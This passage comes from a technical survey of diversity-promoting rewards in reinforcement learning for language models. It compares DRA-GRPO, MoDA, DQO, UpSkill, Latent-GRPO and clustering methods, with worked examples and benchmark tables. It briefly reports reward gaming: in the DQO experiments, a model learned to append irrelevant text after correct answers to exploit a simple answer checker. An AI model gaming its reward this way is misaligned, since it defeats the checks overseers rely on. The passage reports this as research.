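DGRPO doubled the number of distinct responses with a modest loss of quality. DARLING, whose bonus relies on a classifier, improved quality but barely changed diversity, even with five times as many passes over the data. DGRPO's answers became terse. When asked what a time traveller notices first, the untrained model wrote a paragraph, while the model trained with DGRPO wrote a single line. Some of the added distance may therefore come from length and style.

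The version in the last row adds a reward for distance from eight of the starting model's responses. The mean distance rose further, but the number of distinct responses did not, and quality dropped by ten points. Enlarging this version's groups from 8 to 64 responses lowered quality to 69.1 and the number of distinct responses to 24.5.

### DRA-GRPO

Chen and colleagues divide the reward by a response's summed similarity to its group:

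r̃ᵢ = rᵢ / Σⱼ cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)

The sum includes the response itself. It equals n zᵢ · m, or n − (n − 1)dᵢ, so this discount also depends only on how far a response is from the rest. In the wallet group, the sum is 3 for each "Amazon" and 1 for "Fossil". If all four earn a reward of 1, the discounted reward is 0.33 for each "Amazon" and 1 for "Fossil". A response with a reward of 0 still gets 0, however unusual it is.

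Chen and colleagues justify the rule as inverse propensity scoring, which gives more weight to cases that are underrepresented in a sample. They treat the summed similarity as an estimate of how often the model writes that kind of response. The estimate is exact when responses of the same kind have identical embeddings and responses of different kinds have orthogonal ones. If five solutions use one method and a sixth uses another, the sum is then 5 for each of the five and 1 for the sixth, so the sixth gets five times as much reward. But if the cosine similarity between the two methods is 0.8, the sums are 5.8 and 5.0, and the sixth gets only 16% more. Solutions to the same mathematics problem share most of their content, so the correction is probably much weaker in practice than in theory.

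GRPO's scaling restores much of that strength when every response is correct. With equal starting rewards, only diversity separates the responses, and the 16% gap becomes advantages of −0.45 for each common solution and +2.24 for the rare one. Correctness has more effect than diversity when a group contains both right and wrong answers. If one of the five common solutions is instead wrong, earns 0 and has a cosine of 0.8 with the rest, the advantages are +0.38 for each remaining common solution, +0.69 for the rare one and −2.22 for the wrong one.

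In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on 7,000 mathematics problems for 500 steps, with six responses per problem. The reward combined a format check with a correctness score that favoured shorter correct answers. They compared the discount with plain GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt.

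| Training | AIME24 | MATH-500 | AMC23 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 82.8 | 62.9 | 26.5 | 43.3 | 48.9 |
| GRPO | 30.0 | 86.0 | 72.5 | 32.4 | 53.0 | 54.8 |
| GRPO with discount | 36.7 | 86.2 | 75.0 | 32.4 | 53.0 | 56.7 |
| Dr. GRPO | 33.3 | 83.4 | 80.0 | 30.5 | 52.1 | 56.0 |
| Dr. GRPO with discount | 36.7 | 85.2 | 85.0 | 30.5 | 53.8 | 58.2 |

The best average was 58.2%, slightly above the 57.0% of DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which started from the same model and used about 40,000 problems. Chen and colleagues report a training cost of $55, compared with $3,629 for DeepScaleR. Open-RS3, which also used 7,000 problems but no diversity term, reached 56.3%.

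The gains over the direct baselines are 1.9 and 2.2 points, and they come from few problems. AIME24 has 30 problems, so GRPO's improvement there is two more correct answers, which account for 1.3 of the 1.9 points. GRPO's scores on Minerva and OlympiadBench did not change. The table has no margins of error. A stronger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, also gained 0.9 points with GRPO and 0.8 with Dr. GRPO, so the direction is at least consistent.

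It is less clear that diversity caused the gains. Dr. GRPO lacks the scaling that magnifies small gaps, so the rare solution's advantage in the all-correct example would be only about 0.02. Yet the discount helped Dr. GRPO as much as GRPO. The discount also divides every reward by about 5 in a group of six similar responses, and Dr. GRPO doesn't cancel that change of scale. Single-attempt accuracy can't show whether diversity was the cause, because a model can become more accurate without using more methods.

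### Dispersion as a sign of uncertainty

Researchers also use the spread of a group to detect when a model is likely to be wrong. If a question has one right answer but the model's responses scatter, the model probably doesn't know the answer. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025) tested this in *Distance Is All You Need* on four models and four sets of science and arithmetic questions. They sampled ten responses per question and embedded them with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which MoDA also uses for its bonus. Their Radial Dispersion Score adds up the embeddings' ℓ₁ distances from the centre, where the ℓ₁ distance is the sum of the absolute differences across all dimensions.

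They measured how well each score separated questions the model answered wrongly from those it answered correctly. They used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong case scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Score | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Spread, 1 − ‖m‖² | 77.6% |
| Summed unsquared distance | 78.2% |
| Radial Dispersion Score (ℓ₁) | 78.9% |
| Radial Dispersion Score, weighted by the model's probabilities | 79.7% |

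The plain spread does almost as well as the refined versions. Its success ranges from 83% to 93% on school word problems, but only from 62% to 66% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The same number can therefore indicate healthy variety on one prompt and confusion on another. Nguyen and colleagues use it to compare prompts, while a diversity bonus uses it to compare responses to a single prompt. But if a model's answers scatter because it is guessing, the bonus still favours the most unusual guesses.

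Low dispersion doesn't guarantee that the model knows the answer either. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model repeats in all 15 further samples. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports that in that work semantic entropy, a related measure of disagreement, detected such errors with an AUC of 46%, compared with 88% for inconsistent errors.

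### Rewarding closeness instead

If agreement suggests correctness, one could reverse the bonus and reward responses near the centre. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Silence the Judge* with Latent-GRPO, which trains reasoning without a checker or judge. It represents each response by the language model's own internal vector at the last token, instead of using a separate embedding model.

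The method scales these vectors to length 1 and averages them. It then recomputes the average five times, each time giving less weight to vectors far from the current centre, so that outliers have little influence on the result. The response nearest the final centre gets a reward of 1 and the furthest gets 0. In the wallet example, "Amazon" would get an advantage of +0.58 and "Fossil" would get −1.73, the exact opposite of the diversity bonus.

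The idea came from 1,000 attempts at a problem from GSM8K. The 913 correct attempts were on average 0.249 from the centre, and the 34 incorrect ones averaged 1.029. This is a favourable case because 91% of the attempts were correct, so the centre would lie among the correct ones even if the incorrect ones clustered just as tightly. A problem that the model usually gets wrong would be a harder test.

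Training results were good on the whole. The table shows accuracy after training Qwen3 models with three sources of reward:

| Dataset and model | Closeness to centre | Answer checker | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 0.6B | 61.3% | 58.4% | 53.5% |
| GSM8K, 4B | 82.3% | 79.9% | 72.1% |
| MATH, 0.6B | 58.5% | 55.6% | 52.9% |
| MATH, 1.7B | 78.5% | 42.1% | 65.8% |
| MATH, 4B | 77.5% | 62.6% | 77.4% |

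Surprisingly, rewarding closeness to the group's centre worked better than using a checker with access to the right answers. Zhang and colleagues credit the method's graded rewards, since the checker gives only 0 or 1. However, when both were trained with the checker, the 1.7B model scored well below the smaller 0.6B model on MATH, so something probably went wrong in that baseline. The claimed doubling of training speed is relative to a GPT-4o judge that the team limited to two queries per second. Training with the checker was about as fast as training with Latent-GRPO.

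After training on a mixture of reasoning data, the 4B model's average over five benchmarks outside the training data rose from 78.5 to 81.9, but the 0.6B model's fell from 39.5 to 37.2. On MATH-500, the smaller model's score fell from 77.6 to 67.3.

Rewarding agreement can also reinforce a shared mistake. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves this for the simpler reward of matching the majority answer, which drives the probability of the most likely answer towards 1 even if it is wrong. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports a similar pattern in practice. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on AIME 2024 problems with majority votes as labels, agreement rose much faster than when it was trained on the true answers, without a matching gain in accuracy. Training without labels has succeeded in other runs, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the question of when it works as unsettled.

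### New idea or error

The meaning of a large distance depends first on how many good answers the prompt has. On an easy arithmetic question, almost any outlying answer is an error. On the wallet prompt, "Fossil" is an outlier and a good suggestion, but a random string of words would also be far from "Amazon". Distance alone is not enough to distinguish good outliers from bad ones, so an open-ended task needs a separate quality score.

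Most responses to a hard question with one correct answer may be wrong. Suppose four of six responses share one wrong answer, another gives a different wrong answer, and the last is correct. A reward for closeness to the group's centre favours the shared wrong answer, while a distance bonus favours both the correct response and the other wrong one. If DRA-GRPO's discount is applied to a checker's score of 0 or 1, only the correct response is rewarded.

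Althoubi measured how often errors cluster like this. Althoubi ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on five benchmarks, with written reasoning switched on and off and the same weights in both cases. For each problem with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi computed the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers match. This equals 1 minus their mean pairwise distance, if identical answers have a distance of 0 and different ones a distance of 1. Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32B model on MATH-500.

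Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were correct, from 37% to 14% on average. With reasoning, closeness to the centre therefore predicts correctness better across all problems, but when a reasoning model fails, its wrong answers are more likely to agree with each other.

The choice of text to embed also matters. Two correct solutions using different methods can be close together in Latent-GRPO's final-token vectors but far apart in an embedding of the full text. Chen and colleagues compared full-text distances with differences in reward and found no significant correlation for over 80% of prompts. Small groups make such correlations hard to detect, but the result suggests that full-text distance in mathematics is only weakly related to correctness.

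Checking the final answer removes most of the ambiguity, since a distant response with the right answer is at least not an ordinary error, though its reasoning may still be bad. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that Llama models produced more varied outputs than Qwen models throughout training but improved less on new problems. The Llama models often reached correct answers through steps that did not support those answers. A distance bonus that relies on a final-answer check would reward such a solution as readily as a sound new method.

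## Rewarding angular spread, nearest-neighbour distance and volume

A group made up of two sets of near-copies can have the same average distance between responses as a group in which every response is different. A bonus based on average distance, or on distance from the centre, can therefore be the same for both groups. Measures based on each response's closest neighbour, or on how many directions the group covers, can distinguish them using the same embeddings.

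### Measures that separate copies from variety

Let z₁, …, zₙ again be embeddings of length 1 with centre m. Their n × n similarity matrix K has the cosines Kᵢⱼ = zᵢ · zⱼ as entries. The eigenvalues of K add up to n, the group's total squared length, and each one is the part of that total that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions.

- The mean angle is the average of arccos(zᵢ · zⱼ) over all pairs. For small angles, doubling the angle roughly quadruples the cosine distance.
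- The mean resultant length is ‖m‖, and the spherical variance is 1 − ‖m‖.
- The smallest angle is the angle between the two most similar responses.
- The nearest-neighbour distance of response i is the minimum of 1 − zᵢ · zⱼ over all other responses j. Averaging it over i gives a score for the group.
- The determinant det(K) is the squared volume of the slanted box that has the vectors as its edges. For two vectors at an angle θ it is sin²θ.
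- The Vendi score is exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n. It estimates the effective number of distinct items: n identical responses score 1, and n responses at right angles score n.

Suppose two groups of four responses have embeddings in the plane. Group A's embeddings are at 0°, 0°, 180° and 180°, as if two opposite ideas were each given twice. Group B's are at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°.

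| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean angle | 120° | 120° |
| Mean resultant length | 0 | 0 |
| Spherical variance | 1 | 1 |
| Mean cosine distance | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| Smallest angle | 0° | 90° |
| Mean nearest-neighbour distance | 0 | 1 |
| det(K) | 0 | 0 |
| det(I + K) | 5 | 9 |
| Vendi score, cosine kernel | 1 | 2 |

The averages are equal because the large distances between A's opposite vectors offset the zero distances between its copies. Two of A's six pairs are 0° apart and four are 180° apart, while B has four pairs at 90° and two at 180°. In both groups, the angles add up to 720° and the cosine distances add up to 8. The vectors in each group also sum to zero, so m is 0.

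Every response in A has an exact copy, so its nearest-neighbour distance is 0. In B, each response is at a right angle to its nearest neighbour, a cosine distance of 1. The smallest angle also distinguishes the groups, but it depends on a single pair. Tokarchuk and colleagues point out that an otherwise well-spread group with one close pair can have the same smallest angle as a group made up entirely of near-copies.

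The last three rows depend on the eigenvalues. All of A lies on one line, so its eigenvalues are 4, 0, 0 and 0. B divides its length equally between two directions, so its eigenvalues are 2, 2, 0 and 0. Dividing by n gives one share of 1 for A and two shares of ½ for B, so their Vendi scores are 1 and 2. The plain determinant is the product of the eigenvalues and is 0 for both groups, because four vectors in a plane cannot enclose a four-dimensional volume. Adding the identity matrix I raises each eigenvalue by 1, so the products become 5 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 5 and 3 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 9.

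Group A contains two opposite ideas, but it gets the same scores, 1 and 5, as four identical responses would. Reversing a vector changes neither score, because both treat a vector and its opposite as lying in the same direction. A Gaussian kernel, which replaces each cosine with exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²/2), treats opposite vectors as different and gives Vendi scores of 1.98 for A and 3.48 for the other group. The problem is smaller with real text, since embeddings of responses to one prompt rarely point in opposite directions.

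Any of these measures can serve as a reward, whether or not it has a convenient derivative, because the training code computes the reward from finished responses and passes no gradient through it. For example, the spherical variance has the derivative −m/(n‖m‖) with respect to zᵢ when m is not 0, but the code never uses it.

### How much spread, and in how many directions

In a realistic group, the shared topic dominates K. Suppose every pair of four responses has a cosine of 0.87, an angle of about 30°. The eigenvalues are then 3.61, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.13, so the direction the responses share accounts for 90% of the total.

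Subtracting the centre from every embedding removes that direction. The matrix of centred similarities, (zᵢ − m) · (zⱼ − m), has eigenvalues γ₁ ≥ γ₂ ≥ … that describe only the differences. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, summarise them with two numbers:

D = (γ₁ + … + γₙ)/n = 1 − ‖m‖²

I = 1 − γ₁/(γ₁ + … + γₙ)

D is the amount of spread. I (here a number, not the identity matrix) is the share of the spread outside its main direction. Li and colleagues call I "shape anisotropy", although it is highest when the spread is most even.

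In the example, the centred eigenvalues are 0.13, 0.13, 0.13 and 0, so D is about 0.10 and I is 2/3. Two pairs of exact copies, with a cosine distance of 0.195 between the pairs, would have the same D but only one non-zero eigenvalue, so I would be 0. D is 1 for both groups A and B, but I is 0 for A and ½ for B.

Li and colleagues used these numbers to choose training data, not as a reward. For each of 52,000 instructions, they sampled five answers from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct at a temperature of 1.4. They embedded each answer by averaging the model's internal vectors, and scored the instruction by 0.6 D + 0.4 I. They then grouped the instructions by topic into 1,000 clusters and took the highest-scoring instructions from each, 10,000 in total.

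After fine-tuning on this selection, the model averaged 50.85 on tests of reasoning, knowledge and coding, compared with 46.06 after training on a random selection and 47.15 after training on everything. With D alone the average was 43.75, and with I alone it was 43.88. Combining the two clearly helped in this setup, but it is odd that each alone did worse than random selection. The method was also sensitive to other choices. Using 2,000 clusters instead of 1,000 lowered the average to 45.91, erasing the gain over random selection.

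### MoDA: distance from the nearest neighbour

MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, halves the nearest-neighbour distance so that it lies between 0 and 1:

bᵢ = min over j ≠ i of (1 − zᵢ · zⱼ)/2

A response that passes the quality threshold receives a diversity bonus of 100 · bᵢ, so a cosine distance of 0.1 from its nearest neighbour gives a bonus of 5. If two responses are identical, an outlier cannot raise their bonus, as it can when the reward is an average distance.

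Comparing six embeddings takes only 15 dot products. Sampling, scoring and embedding the responses takes more compute, as does producing the five reference responses per prompt that are used to set the quality threshold before training. Two passes over the 10,000 training prompts took about 24 hours on four H200 GPUs. Four-fifths of those prompts were general instructions and the rest were open-ended questions from Infinite-Chat.

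The evaluation drew ten responses per prompt and rotated through the role numbers. It covered held-out Infinite-Chat questions, NoveltyBench and two scientific benchmarks, HypoBench and PreScience. In HypoBench, the model proposes hypotheses that could explain a dataset. In PreScience, it writes the title and abstract of a plausible future paper. The table compares Qwen3-8B before and after training, with its written reasoning switched off.

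| Benchmark | Mean cosine distance | Vendi score | Discriminator | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite-Chat | 0.132 → 0.482 | 1.83 → 4.40 | 0.400 → 0.472 | none |
| NoveltyBench | 0.224 → 0.470 | 2.36 → 4.19 | 0.493 → 0.537 | 4.58 → 5.47 |
| HypoBench | 0.144 → 0.547 | 1.91 → 4.91 | 0.384 → 0.480 | 4.03 → 3.80 |
| PreScience | 0.155 → 0.176 | 1.94 → 2.10 | 0.431 → 0.440 | 4.25 → 3.96 |

The embedding-based scores rose steeply on three of the four benchmarks. On Infinite-Chat, the mean distance rose by 265%, while the discriminator score rose by only 18%. The discriminator is a small classifier trained to predict whether two responses differ in meaning, using labels based on whether each response implies the other. The two scales aren't directly comparable, though. Even a model trained for diversity alone, with a mean distance of 0.993, reached only 0.656 on the discriminator.

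The Vendi score adds only a little information to the mean distance. Ten responses all 0.132 apart would score 1.87, almost the same as the untrained model's 1.83. Ten responses all 0.482 apart would score 5.14, while the trained model scored 4.40. This gap suggests that the trained model's responses were unevenly spaced, with some still close together, although averaging over different prompts could also produce it.

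On the PreScience benchmark, diversity barely increased and quality fell slightly. With Llama-3.1-8B as the starting model, the mean distance fell from 0.514 to 0.470. The test used only ten research contexts, so it is weak evidence either way.

With written reasoning switched on, the mean distance on Infinite-Chat rose from 0.136 to 0.909, which is suspiciously high for ten answers to the same question. In Liu and Shu's work, random pairs of Reddit comments had an average distance of 0.889 with mpnet, a different embedding model from the one in MoDA's reward. On NoveltyBench, the mean distance rose to 0.800 while quality dropped from 4.90 to 3.39. Some of the extra distance probably came from answers that strayed from the prompt.

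The printed examples show both variety and odd patterns. Asked for a well-received book, the untrained model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. The trained model named six different books, but four of them had "Night" or "Midnight" in the title. Asked for a rum cocktail, the trained model suggested a mojito and five drinks it seems to have invented, such as "The Midnight Mallard". The untrained model did little better, since half of its answers were margaritas, which people normally make with tequila.

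In ordinary use, where the prompt contains no role number, training raised average accuracy on seven general benchmarks from 62.9% to 73.2% without written reasoning and from 75.8% to 76.8% with it. However, accuracy on GSM8K with written reasoning fell from 90.3% to 83.9%.

A set of shorter runs helps separate the effect of the roles from the effect of the reward. Accuracy in these runs is the average on the general benchmarks when the prompts contain role numbers.

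| Variant | Mean distance, Infinite-Chat | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with six roles | 0.145 | 56.6% |
| Quality reward only | 0.131 | 61.8% |
| Diversity reward only | 0.993 | 10.7% |
| Full reward, one role | 0.239 | 69.9% |
| Full reward, six roles | 0.257 | 71.6% |

The numbered roles did little without training, and training with the full reward worked nearly as well when every response had the same role. The gain therefore came mostly from the reward rather than from competition between roles. Hand-written personas such as "a skeptical analyst" had a mean distance of 0.194, which was worse than the single role.

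In the ablation, the full method's distance is 0.257, much lower than the 0.482 in the main results, possibly because the ablation runs lasted two passes over the data instead of four. An earlier workshop abstract of *Forty Shades of Blue* reports a diversity gain of only 29.1%, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the setup.

### DQO: the volume of a group

Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO) rewards the volume that a group's embeddings span. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, start from the objective

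maximise  E[Σᵢ r(yᵢ) + α log det(K)] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

where α is the weight on diversity. When α equals β, the ideal solution has a simple geometric form. Stretch each embedding z to √(p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/α)) · z, so that its direction represents the response's meaning and its length grows with the reward. The probability of sampling a group is then proportional to the squared volume that its stretched vectors span. Longer vectors and wider angles both increase the volume.

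This objective is hard to use directly. If two responses are identical, det(K) is 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity. DQO therefore uses det(I + K), which is never below 1. It also gives each response a separate bonus by comparing the determinant with and without it:

bᵢ = α log [ det(I + K) / det(I + K₋ᵢ) ]

K₋ᵢ is the similarity matrix of the other n − 1 responses. Its log-determinant does not depend on response i, so subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged. The subtraction also makes the update less noisy.

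The ratio inside the logarithm also equals

1 + zᵢᵀ (I + S₋ᵢ)⁻¹ zᵢ

where S₋ᵢ is the sum of zⱼzⱼᵀ over the other responses. It is large when the others leave the direction of zᵢ uncovered. Chen and colleagues prove that the logarithm lies between 0 and log(1 + n), and for vectors of length 1 the range is narrower still. It runs from log(1 + 1/n), when all the responses are identical, to log 2, when a response is at right angles to all the others. In a group of four, those limits are 0.22 and 0.69.

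The group (1, 0), (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) from the discussion of distance to the centre shows how the choice of measure affects the update. Each column gives the advantages when one measure is the only reward.

| Response | Squared distance to centre | Nearest-neighbour distance | DQO bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), each of two | −0.33 | −0.90 | −0.58 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | −1.00 | +0.30 | −0.58 |
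| (0, 1) | +1.67 | +1.51 | +1.73 |

The nearest-neighbour distance gives the middle response a positive advantage. DQO treats it exactly like the duplicates here, because the other three vectors already span the plane it lies in. In an embedding space with hundreds of dimensions, a genuinely different response will usually have some component outside the span of the others.

Chen and colleagues compared the volume measure with average distance in a small experiment. They asked models to recommend a city for travel and give a reason, and sampled 100 answers from each model.

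| Training | Cities recommended |
|---|---|
| GRPO | Tokyo 97, New York 3 |
| DQO with mean pairwise distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 |
| DQO with determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven others once each |

With the average distance, two cities made up 85% of the answers, much like the two clusters of group A. The Vendi scores are 1.1, 3.0 and 4.6 if every city is treated as completely different from the others. The determinant produced the most diverse answers, though two cities still made up two-thirds of them. These results come from only one prompt, and the most common cities might be different in another training run.

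The larger experiments covered four tasks. For instructions from the Dolly dataset, news summaries and short stories, Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B with PPO, an older method than GRPO that trains a second network to predict rewards. For mathematics problems from GSM8K, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO. They used a reward model to score quality even for mathematics, because the trained model learned to add irrelevant text after a correct answer when they used a simple answer checker. Unless stated otherwise, groups had four responses and α was 1.

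The table below also includes a method that uses no embeddings and instead rewards uncertainty about the next token. Wording diversity is the share of distinct four-word sequences among all those in ten responses. The scores are reward-model points for Dolly and percentages for GSM8K.

| Task | Training | Wording diversity | One response | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | PPO | 0.64 | 5.65 | 8.39 |
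| Dolly | Token uncertainty | 0.75 | 4.71 | 7.70 |
| Dolly | DQO | 0.69 | 5.92 | 8.74 |
| GSM8K | GRPO | 0.32 | 76.8 | 87.9 |
| GSM8K | Token uncertainty | 0.38 | 77.0 | 92.6 |
| GSM8K | DQO | 0.42 | 76.3 | 91.2 |
| GSM8K | DQO, α = 5 | 0.62 | 77.7 | 93.3 |

DQO raised the best-of-ten score on both tasks without changing the single-response score much. The method without embeddings did slightly better than DQO at its default setting on GSM8K, but it lowered quality on Dolly. A fourth method, which favours responses to which the model assigns low probability, nearly matched DQO on Dolly, but its best-of-ten score on GSM8K was only 80.4.

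The gain for single Dolly responses is doubtful. Chen and colleagues report a score of 5.92 for DQO in their main comparison and 6.56 for what appears to be the same configuration in a later one. This difference of 0.64 is larger than DQO's 0.27 lead over PPO. The best-of-ten score is 8.74 in both comparisons.

Most of the diversity measures in these experiments count shared words, so they are independent of the embeddings in the reward but cannot show that the meanings became more varied. GPT-4o-mini also judged DQO's responses more diverse, and people agreed with it on most of the 18 prompts in a small study.

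The results changed little with other embedding models or a Gaussian kernel, but they depended a lot on the weight of the identity matrix. When Chen and colleagues used 0.1 · I instead of I on Dolly, wording diversity reached 0.96 and the score for one response fell from 6.56 to 3.44. A smaller identity term restores the steep penalty for near-copies, which can then outweigh quality.

Computing the determinant for a group of n responses takes on the order of n³ operations, which is trivial when n is below ten. Embedding the responses takes more computation, but the total overhead was still small. With DQO, a training step took 41.5 seconds on Dolly, compared with 41.0 for the baseline, and 22.5 seconds on story writing, compared with 21.0. DQO was slightly faster than the baseline on the other two tasks, so most of these differences are probably noise.

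### Separating strategies in embedding space

A third kind of reward asks for differences that the user can reproduce. Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, put a strategy number z from 1 to 5 before each prompt and train the model so that each number leads to its own kind of response. For an embedding e of a response to one prompt, the mutual information is

I(e; z) = H(z) − H(z | e)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result shows how much the embedding reveals about the strategy number. It is 0 if all strategies produce the same mix of responses, and ln 5, or about 1.61, if the embedding always identifies the strategy.

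This reward depends on how easily each strategy can be recognised, rather than on distance or volume. If the two copies at 0° in group A came from one strategy and those at 180° from another, the mutual information would be at its maximum for two strategies. It would be just as high if the two clusters were 1° apart, as long as they did not overlap. Repetition within a strategy helps because it makes the strategy easier to recognise.

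Shah and colleagues wanted a reward based on embeddings because differences between token probabilities often reflected formatting or paraphrase. For each prompt, they sampled six responses under each of five strategies and embedded all 30. They estimated the mutual information between strategy and embedding with the Kraskov–Stögbauer–Grassberger method, which infers the density of points from the distances to their nearest neighbours. The estimate is high when a response's neighbours mostly share its strategy.

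Shah and colleagues describe the method's results as statistically insignificant or negative. Adding the semantic reward to a token-based one sometimes helped a small distilled reasoning model, but other runs were unstable. With Qwen2.5-7B, some strategies often collapsed into incoherent or repetitive text. *Structured Response Diversity with Mutual Information*, an earlier workshop paper by Shah, Yang and colleagues, presented the semantic reward as one of two complementary methods and noted its instability.

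They blame noise in the estimator, which is plausible because 30 points are too few to estimate density well in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Using more points would take more compute, and the method already needs 30 responses per prompt, where DQO uses four and MoDA six. A second problem may be that the estimate is a single number for all 30 responses, so GRPO would cancel it when subtracting the group average. The estimate can affect the update only if the training code compares responses across prompts or divides the reward among the responses.

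The token-based version worked better. It rewards a response by

Σₜ log [ p(yₜ | z) / ((1/5) Σ_z′ p(yₜ | z′)) ]

where p(yₜ | z) is the probability of the response's token yₜ, given the prompt, the earlier tokens and strategy z. If a token has a probability of 0.5 under its own strategy and 0.1 under the other four, the average is 0.18 and the token adds ln(0.5/0.18), or about 1.02. Shah and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 GSM8K problems and tested them on 500 others, with one response from each strategy. The table shows the best runs.

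| Model | GRPO, pass@1 | With token reward, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@5 | With token reward, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.5% | 64.7% | 89.8% | 93.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.2% | 78.0% | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | 20.4% | 75.6% | 60.6% |

Pass@5 rose by 16 problems for Qwen and four for Llama, but the smallest model became much worse. Using 10 or 20 strategies did not increase the chance of at least one correct answer.

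Many of the learned strategies differed in presentation rather than method. One Qwen model answered in Spanish, Chinese or programming syntax, depending on the number. In an example about three people's laundry, two strategies performed the same divisions and subtraction, and the only difference was that one used letters for the unknowns. An embedding-based reward might not prevent this, because changing the language also changes the embedding.

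Shah and colleagues also prove a link between mutual information and pass@k, but it depends on strategies having different chances of success. If two strategies solve a problem 90% and 10% of the time, trying each once gives a 91% chance of at least one success. Two attempts at 50% each have the same average success rate but only a 75% chance of at least one success. If one strategy gives the other's solution in Spanish and is just as likely to be right, mutual information can be at its maximum even though switching strategies for the second attempt gains nothing.

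## Rewarding responses in rare clusters

A cluster-based diversity reward sorts a group's responses into clusters and gives a response more when few of the others share its cluster. The distance between clusters doesn't affect the reward, so a trainer doesn't need to tune a weight to one embedding model's distances. However, the reward depends heavily on where the clustering method draws the boundaries.

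Suppose that, of eight responses to the wallet prompt, three name Amazon, two name eBay, and the other three name Fossil, Coach and a local craft market. Grouping them into online marketplaces, leather brands and local shops gives clusters of 5, 2 and 1.

### Ways to form clusters

| Method | Input | Main settings | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | Embeddings | Number of clusters | Very low | Splits or merges kinds to reach the set number |
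| HDBSCAN | Embeddings or other vectors | Smallest cluster size | Low | Leaves a unique response without a cluster |
| Fixed bank of centres | Embeddings | Reference collection, number of centres | Low after one clustering in advance | Puts a new kind in an old region |
| Equivalence classifier | Pairs of responses | Training labels, threshold | One run of a small model per pair | Contradictory verdicts |
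| Language-model judge | All responses at once | Prompt, judge model | One long query to a large model | Shifting idea of what counts as a kind |

The k-means algorithm assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The user sets the number of clusters in advance, which is a serious drawback in a small group. With three clusters, eight paraphrases of "Amazon" would normally still be split three ways, and the responses in the smallest cluster would get a rarity bonus for their wording.

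K-means is better suited to large collections. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) runs it once, before training, on about 12,500 problems from the MATH dataset to get 128 fixed cluster centres. Each new text joins the cluster whose centre has the highest cosine similarity to the text's embedding. Because the centres never move, the clusters stay the same throughout training, so the code can count how many texts fall in each one over time. Embedding and assigning the texts added 2.4 minutes to a training round of 145 minutes. However, a kind of problem missing from MATH has no cluster of its own.

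HDBSCAN finds dense regions separated by sparse ones and sets the number of clusters itself. It links all the points into a tree, treating points with few close neighbours as further away than they are. It then cuts the longest links first and keeps the groups that persist over a wide range of cut-offs. Any point outside these groups is noise. *The Past Is Not Past* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the smallest cluster size to 2, so two near-copies are enough to form a cluster. The craft market in the wallet example would still be noise. A rarity reward has to treat each noise point as its own cluster, since grouping them would make several unique responses look like a common kind.

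Agglomerative clustering merges the closest clusters until every remaining distance between clusters exceeds a threshold, so a response far from all the others keeps its own cluster. *Ask to Distill* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to generated questions. It measures distance with BLEU, a score based on shared word sequences, and so needs no embedding model during training. But two paraphrases with few words in common can end up in different clusters.

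A trained equivalence classifier reads two responses together and predicts whether they are equivalent. For DARLING, Li and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT-base, a small text encoder, on 1,000 human-labelled pairs. It agreed with people on 78% of 100 held-out pairs, more than GPT-4o or o1-mini did. For mathematics, they fine-tuned Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which matched 89% of the labels, but those labels came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rather than people.

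Eight responses form 28 pairs. If errors were independent, a classifier that is right on 78% of pairs would get all 28 right in only about one group in a thousand, and one that is right on 89% would do so in about one in 26. Real errors tend to occur together, so the true rates should be higher, but many groups probably still contain at least one error. The classifier's outputs can also conflict, for instance if it matches A with B and B with C but not A with C. If the code merges all linked responses, one false link to an "Amazon" response would move the craft market response from a cluster of one to a cluster of six.

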